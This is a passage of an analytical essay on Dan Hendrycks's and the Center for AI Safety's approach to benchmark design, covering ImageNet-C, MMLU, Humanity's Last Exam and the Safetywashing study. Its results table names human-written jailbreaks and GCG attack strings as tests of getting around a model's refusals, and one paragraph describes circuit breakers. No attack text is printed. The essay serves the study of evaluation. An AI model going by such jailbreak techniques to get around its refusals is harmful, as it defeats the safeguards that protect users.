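| Include a trivial baseline and a method that beats it | The MSP and the abnormality module | Close |
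| Avoid updating the benchmark | Everyone downloads the same ImageNet-C files | Close |
| Use at least a few thousand test examples | ImageNet-A has 7,500 and ImageNet-R 30,000, but Real Blurry Images has 1,000 | Mostly close |
| Give the scores for guessing and for people | The MSP paper prints guessing levels, but nobody took the ImageNet-C test | Partial |
| Include many sources of variation | ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions | Partial |

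The advice about baselines is the most telling match with Hendrycks's earlier work because both the practice and the reasons for it agree. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel included the abnormality module to show that the MSP could be beaten. The Center for AI Safety tells benchmark designers to show that new methods can make progress, since researchers avoid problems that look either finished or hopeless. It adds that designers who try their own benchmark will discover what makes it awkward to use.

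The Center for AI Safety's later advice on variation is partly a criticism of ImageNet-C, whether or not Hendrycks meant it that way. A program can produce endless examples, but the Center points out that a random number in the program adds only one source of variation. By this standard, ImageNet-C has much less variety than one might expect from 3.75 million images. Mintun and colleagues had made a similar point in 2021, when they compared the 15 corruptions to a test set of 15 examples. The Center prefers data from the internet, which many separate processes have shaped. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R come closer to that ideal because they use photographs and artworks from Flickr and other sites.

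The Center for AI Safety also asks designers to keep producing good research on their own benchmarks after publication, because other researchers may exploit a quirk of the benchmark without solving the underlying problem, and reviewers don't always notice. Hendrycks had done so with AugMix, which left out operations that overlapped with the ImageNet-C corruptions.

### From free choice to a single number

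Some of this advice reverses Hendrycks's earlier views. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel let other researchers choose their own test data. By 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich were distributing fixed images and discouraging people from generating their own. The later post turns that practice into a rule that results should stay comparable over time.

The Center for AI Safety's preference for a single score follows less directly from Hendrycks's earlier work. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), he and his colleagues asked researchers to test on several kinds of distribution shift. Two years later, the Center urged designers to average the parts of a benchmark into one number and called resistance to this "a very bad idea". It argued that nobody can keep a dozen slightly different scores in mind and that a benchmark with one score is more likely to catch on.

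The two positions are compatible if each benchmark has one score and researchers use several benchmarks. They are still in tension, because an average helps a benchmark attract researchers but doesn't show the separate results that help an engineer choose a model. Suppose one classifier is right on 60% of blurred pictures and 60% of snowy ones, while another is right on 30% and 90%. Both average 60%, but only the second is a good choice for a fixed camera on a snowy road.

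### Other sources of the strategy

In the September 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Hendrycks traced this outlook to computer vision, where he trained as a researcher. Image tasks were then the main way to judge progress in deep learning, and researchers judged new ideas mainly by how well they performed, giving little weight to elegant theory. The interview is direct evidence that vision research shaped his approach, but the culture he describes was common to the whole field, not specific to robustness.

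*Devising ML Metrics* also notes that ImageNet's large number of classes made high scores harder to game, which became clear only about a decade after the original list. The Center for AI Safety therefore advises designers to copy the features of successful benchmarks even when nobody can say why they work.

MMLU, the test of knowledge in 57 subjects that Hendrycks and others released in 2020, is another likely influence. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that new language benchmarks were becoming too easy every few months. He had been building a test of ethical understanding and needed harder questions, so he turned first to law and then to almost any exam written for people. In that account, the need for difficult questions came from language models, not from ImageNet-A. MMLU became a standard way for developers to compare their leading models, so by 2022 Hendrycks had seen difficult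 tests succeed with both pictures and text. The record doesn't show which success mattered more to him.

Progress on image robustness had disappointed Hendrycks. In the same interview, he estimated it at one or two percentage points a year on a simple task and said the problem had looked "almost hopeless". He was more optimistic about circuit breakers, a method his group had developed for language models, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. He conceded that this would not help a model classify an attacked picture correctly, but thought that failing safely might be enough. His image work repeatedly involves the same choice between a right answer and a safe refusal, though he did not make that comparison in the interview.

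### Prizes and Humanity's Last Exam

The Center also offered other people up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas through its SafeBench competition. Rewarding ideas fits the view in *Devising ML Metrics* that finding a good idea is the hard part and collecting the data is mostly routine work.

Humanity's Last Exam (2025) is a much larger collective project. Hendrycks described the plan to The Cognitive Revolution shortly before submissions opened. Specialists would submit questions from their own fields, and the organisers would accept only those that both existing models and other experts found difficult. He expected more than 1,000 contributors, prizes totalling roughly $500,000 to $1 million, and initial model scores between zero and 10%.

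He also wanted more questions than GPQA, a set of about 500 difficult science questions, on which he thought a score could be off by five points either way. The usual formula gives nearly the same figure. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points,

and two standard errors are about 4.5 points. With ImageNet-A's 7,500 pictures, two standard errors would be only 1.2 points.

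The screening resembles adversarial filtration, since in both the designers keep only items that current models get wrong. The connection is again an inference. Hendrycks introduced the exam as a successor to MMLU, and language researchers had used filtration before he applied it to images. The aims also differ, because the exam's questions are supposed to be hard for experts too, while most people can recognise the objects in ImageNet-A.

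Screening of this kind tends to concentrate mistakes. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, 190 of those survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones survive too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about 21%. This makes the later check by people very important, whether by experts for the exam or by graduate students for ImageNet-A.

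A high score on the exam would show expert knowledge, which is a capability rather than a safety property. But Hendrycks sees a use for such measurements in safety policy. Discussing another planned test, of pattern recognition, he told The Cognitive Revolution that any attempt to limit how fast AI improves would need questions that stay hard after models surpass people. He hopes scores stay low on some tests, including one that would ask a model what to do next in a virology laboratory. A high score on that test would mean the model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

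### Do safety scores only follow capability?

In the 2023 talk, Hendrycks described an easy way to write a weak safety paper. A researcher trains a model on ten times as much data, sees its anomaly-detection score rise, and announces an advance in safety, even though the model has simply become better at most things.

A year later, the Center's researchers checked how many safety benchmarks allow this. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the title word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks had the idea for the study, and he and Steven Basart had also been among the creators of ImageNet-A, one of the benchmarks it tests. The method has three steps:

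1. Run many models on a range of capability tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Rescale the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

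If there are n models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the Spearman correlation without ties is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

In the 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the first component explained about 71% of the variation in capability scores. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score. They count a correlation below 40% as low, while the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

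The table shows their main results on robustness, with higher safety scores always meaning greater robustness.

| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that fooled a network | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Photographs with small changes computed to fool the network under test | −41.8% |
| ANLI | Questions about text, written to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
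| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other alterations | 65.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| GCG | Computed strings of text with the same purpose | −28.4% |

ImageNet-A and ANLI are fixed sets built from the failures of older models, and more capable models do better on both. Attacks such as PGD target the weaknesses of the model under test, so general ability gives less protection. Ren and colleagues accept that the fixed sets may once have measured something distinct, but say scores on them are now largely indistinguishable from overall performance. They draw a similar conclusion for about half of the safety benchmarks in the study.

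The study's conclusion about ImageNet-A is too broad. Its vision results come from 63 networks trained on adversarial examples, which are a specialised group. CLIP, which is not in that group, did far better on ImageNet-A than ResNet-152, a network with similar accuracy on ordinary images, so the test can still separate models whose training data differ enough. The study also has no results for ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. It leaves out anomaly detection on the grounds that the area lacks well-established benchmarks, which is odd because Hendrycks had long worked on it and OpenOOD already existed.

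A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant either. A car that recognises pedestrians in fog is safer than one that doesn't, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with where safety researchers should spend their time. If larger models will solve a problem anyway, those researchers could do more good by working on problems that persist or get worse. This is reasonable advice for planning research, but it's little help to a hospital deciding whether to use a particular classifier now.

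A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would have a correlation near zero.

### The control that researchers dropped

Ren and colleagues also write that early corruption researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted towards metrics that correlate with it more strongly. ImageNet-C's relative mCE fits their description of the early metrics. It subtracts a model's error on clean pictures, and it showed no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich had therefore built a guard against safetywashing into the benchmark years before the term was used in this debate.

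The preference for one headline number may have helped weaken that guard. A researcher who reports only one score will probably choose the mCE, which is simpler and rewards any gain in accuracy. This explanation is a guess, and Ren and colleagues do not offer it. They conclude that researchers tend to follow the rules for using a benchmark less closely once it becomes popular. They say one rule is still common in OOD detection, the MSP paper's recommendation to compare detectors on the same model.

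Their preferred solution is to build the control into the score itself, and their example is calibration. For a given level of confidence c, let a be the share of answers that are right. The Brier score, in a simplified form that looks only at the chosen answer, is the average of

(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

A lower Brier score is better. Its first term measures calibration, and its second mostly reflects accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another that is right 90% of the time and always 80% confident scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second model scores better, although only the first is perfectly calibrated. Across image classifiers, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 98.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, compared with 15.2% for a measure based on the first term alone.

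Effective robustness applies the same idea to distribution shift. It counts only the accuracy on shifted data that exceeds what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. This measure would suit the Center's goal of separating safety from capability better than the mCE does, but it needs a reliable trend line and is harder to explain briefly.

By the same standard, Humanity's Last Exam is probably a capability benchmark, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 77.7% for GPQA, a similar benchmark. The Center can consistently present the exam as a way to track what models can do, but a rising score on it would not be progress on safety.

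### Scores and risk

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in the tests and in how they relate to the outside world. Drawing on engineering and established theories of risk, they recommend that designers follow risk management principles, map what can and can't be measured, and use better probabilistic metrics. They also want a clearer connection between a benchmark's score and what it is meant to measure.

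ImageNet-C's score, for example, weights fog and snow equally, but at a particular site, 9% of a camera's pictures may show fog and 1% snow. Suppose classifier A mislabels 20% of foggy pictures and 40% of snowy ones, and classifier B does the reverse. Both have an average error of 30%. But at that site, A's mistakes in fog and snow would affect 2.2% of all pictures (0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 40%) and B's would affect 3.8%. A full estimate of risk would also weigh the harm from each mistake, since missing a pedestrian is worse than missing a litter bin.

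Hendrycks and Dietterich could not have known those weights for every site, and scores would no longer be comparable if each user supplied their own. Comparability is part of what the Center for AI Safety calls clear evaluation, which it considers perhaps the most important quality of a benchmark. An engineer can still do the calculation for one site, because ImageNet-C also gives a separate error for each corruption. To do so, the engineer needs to know how often fog occurs where the camera will be used and how serious a mistake would be there.
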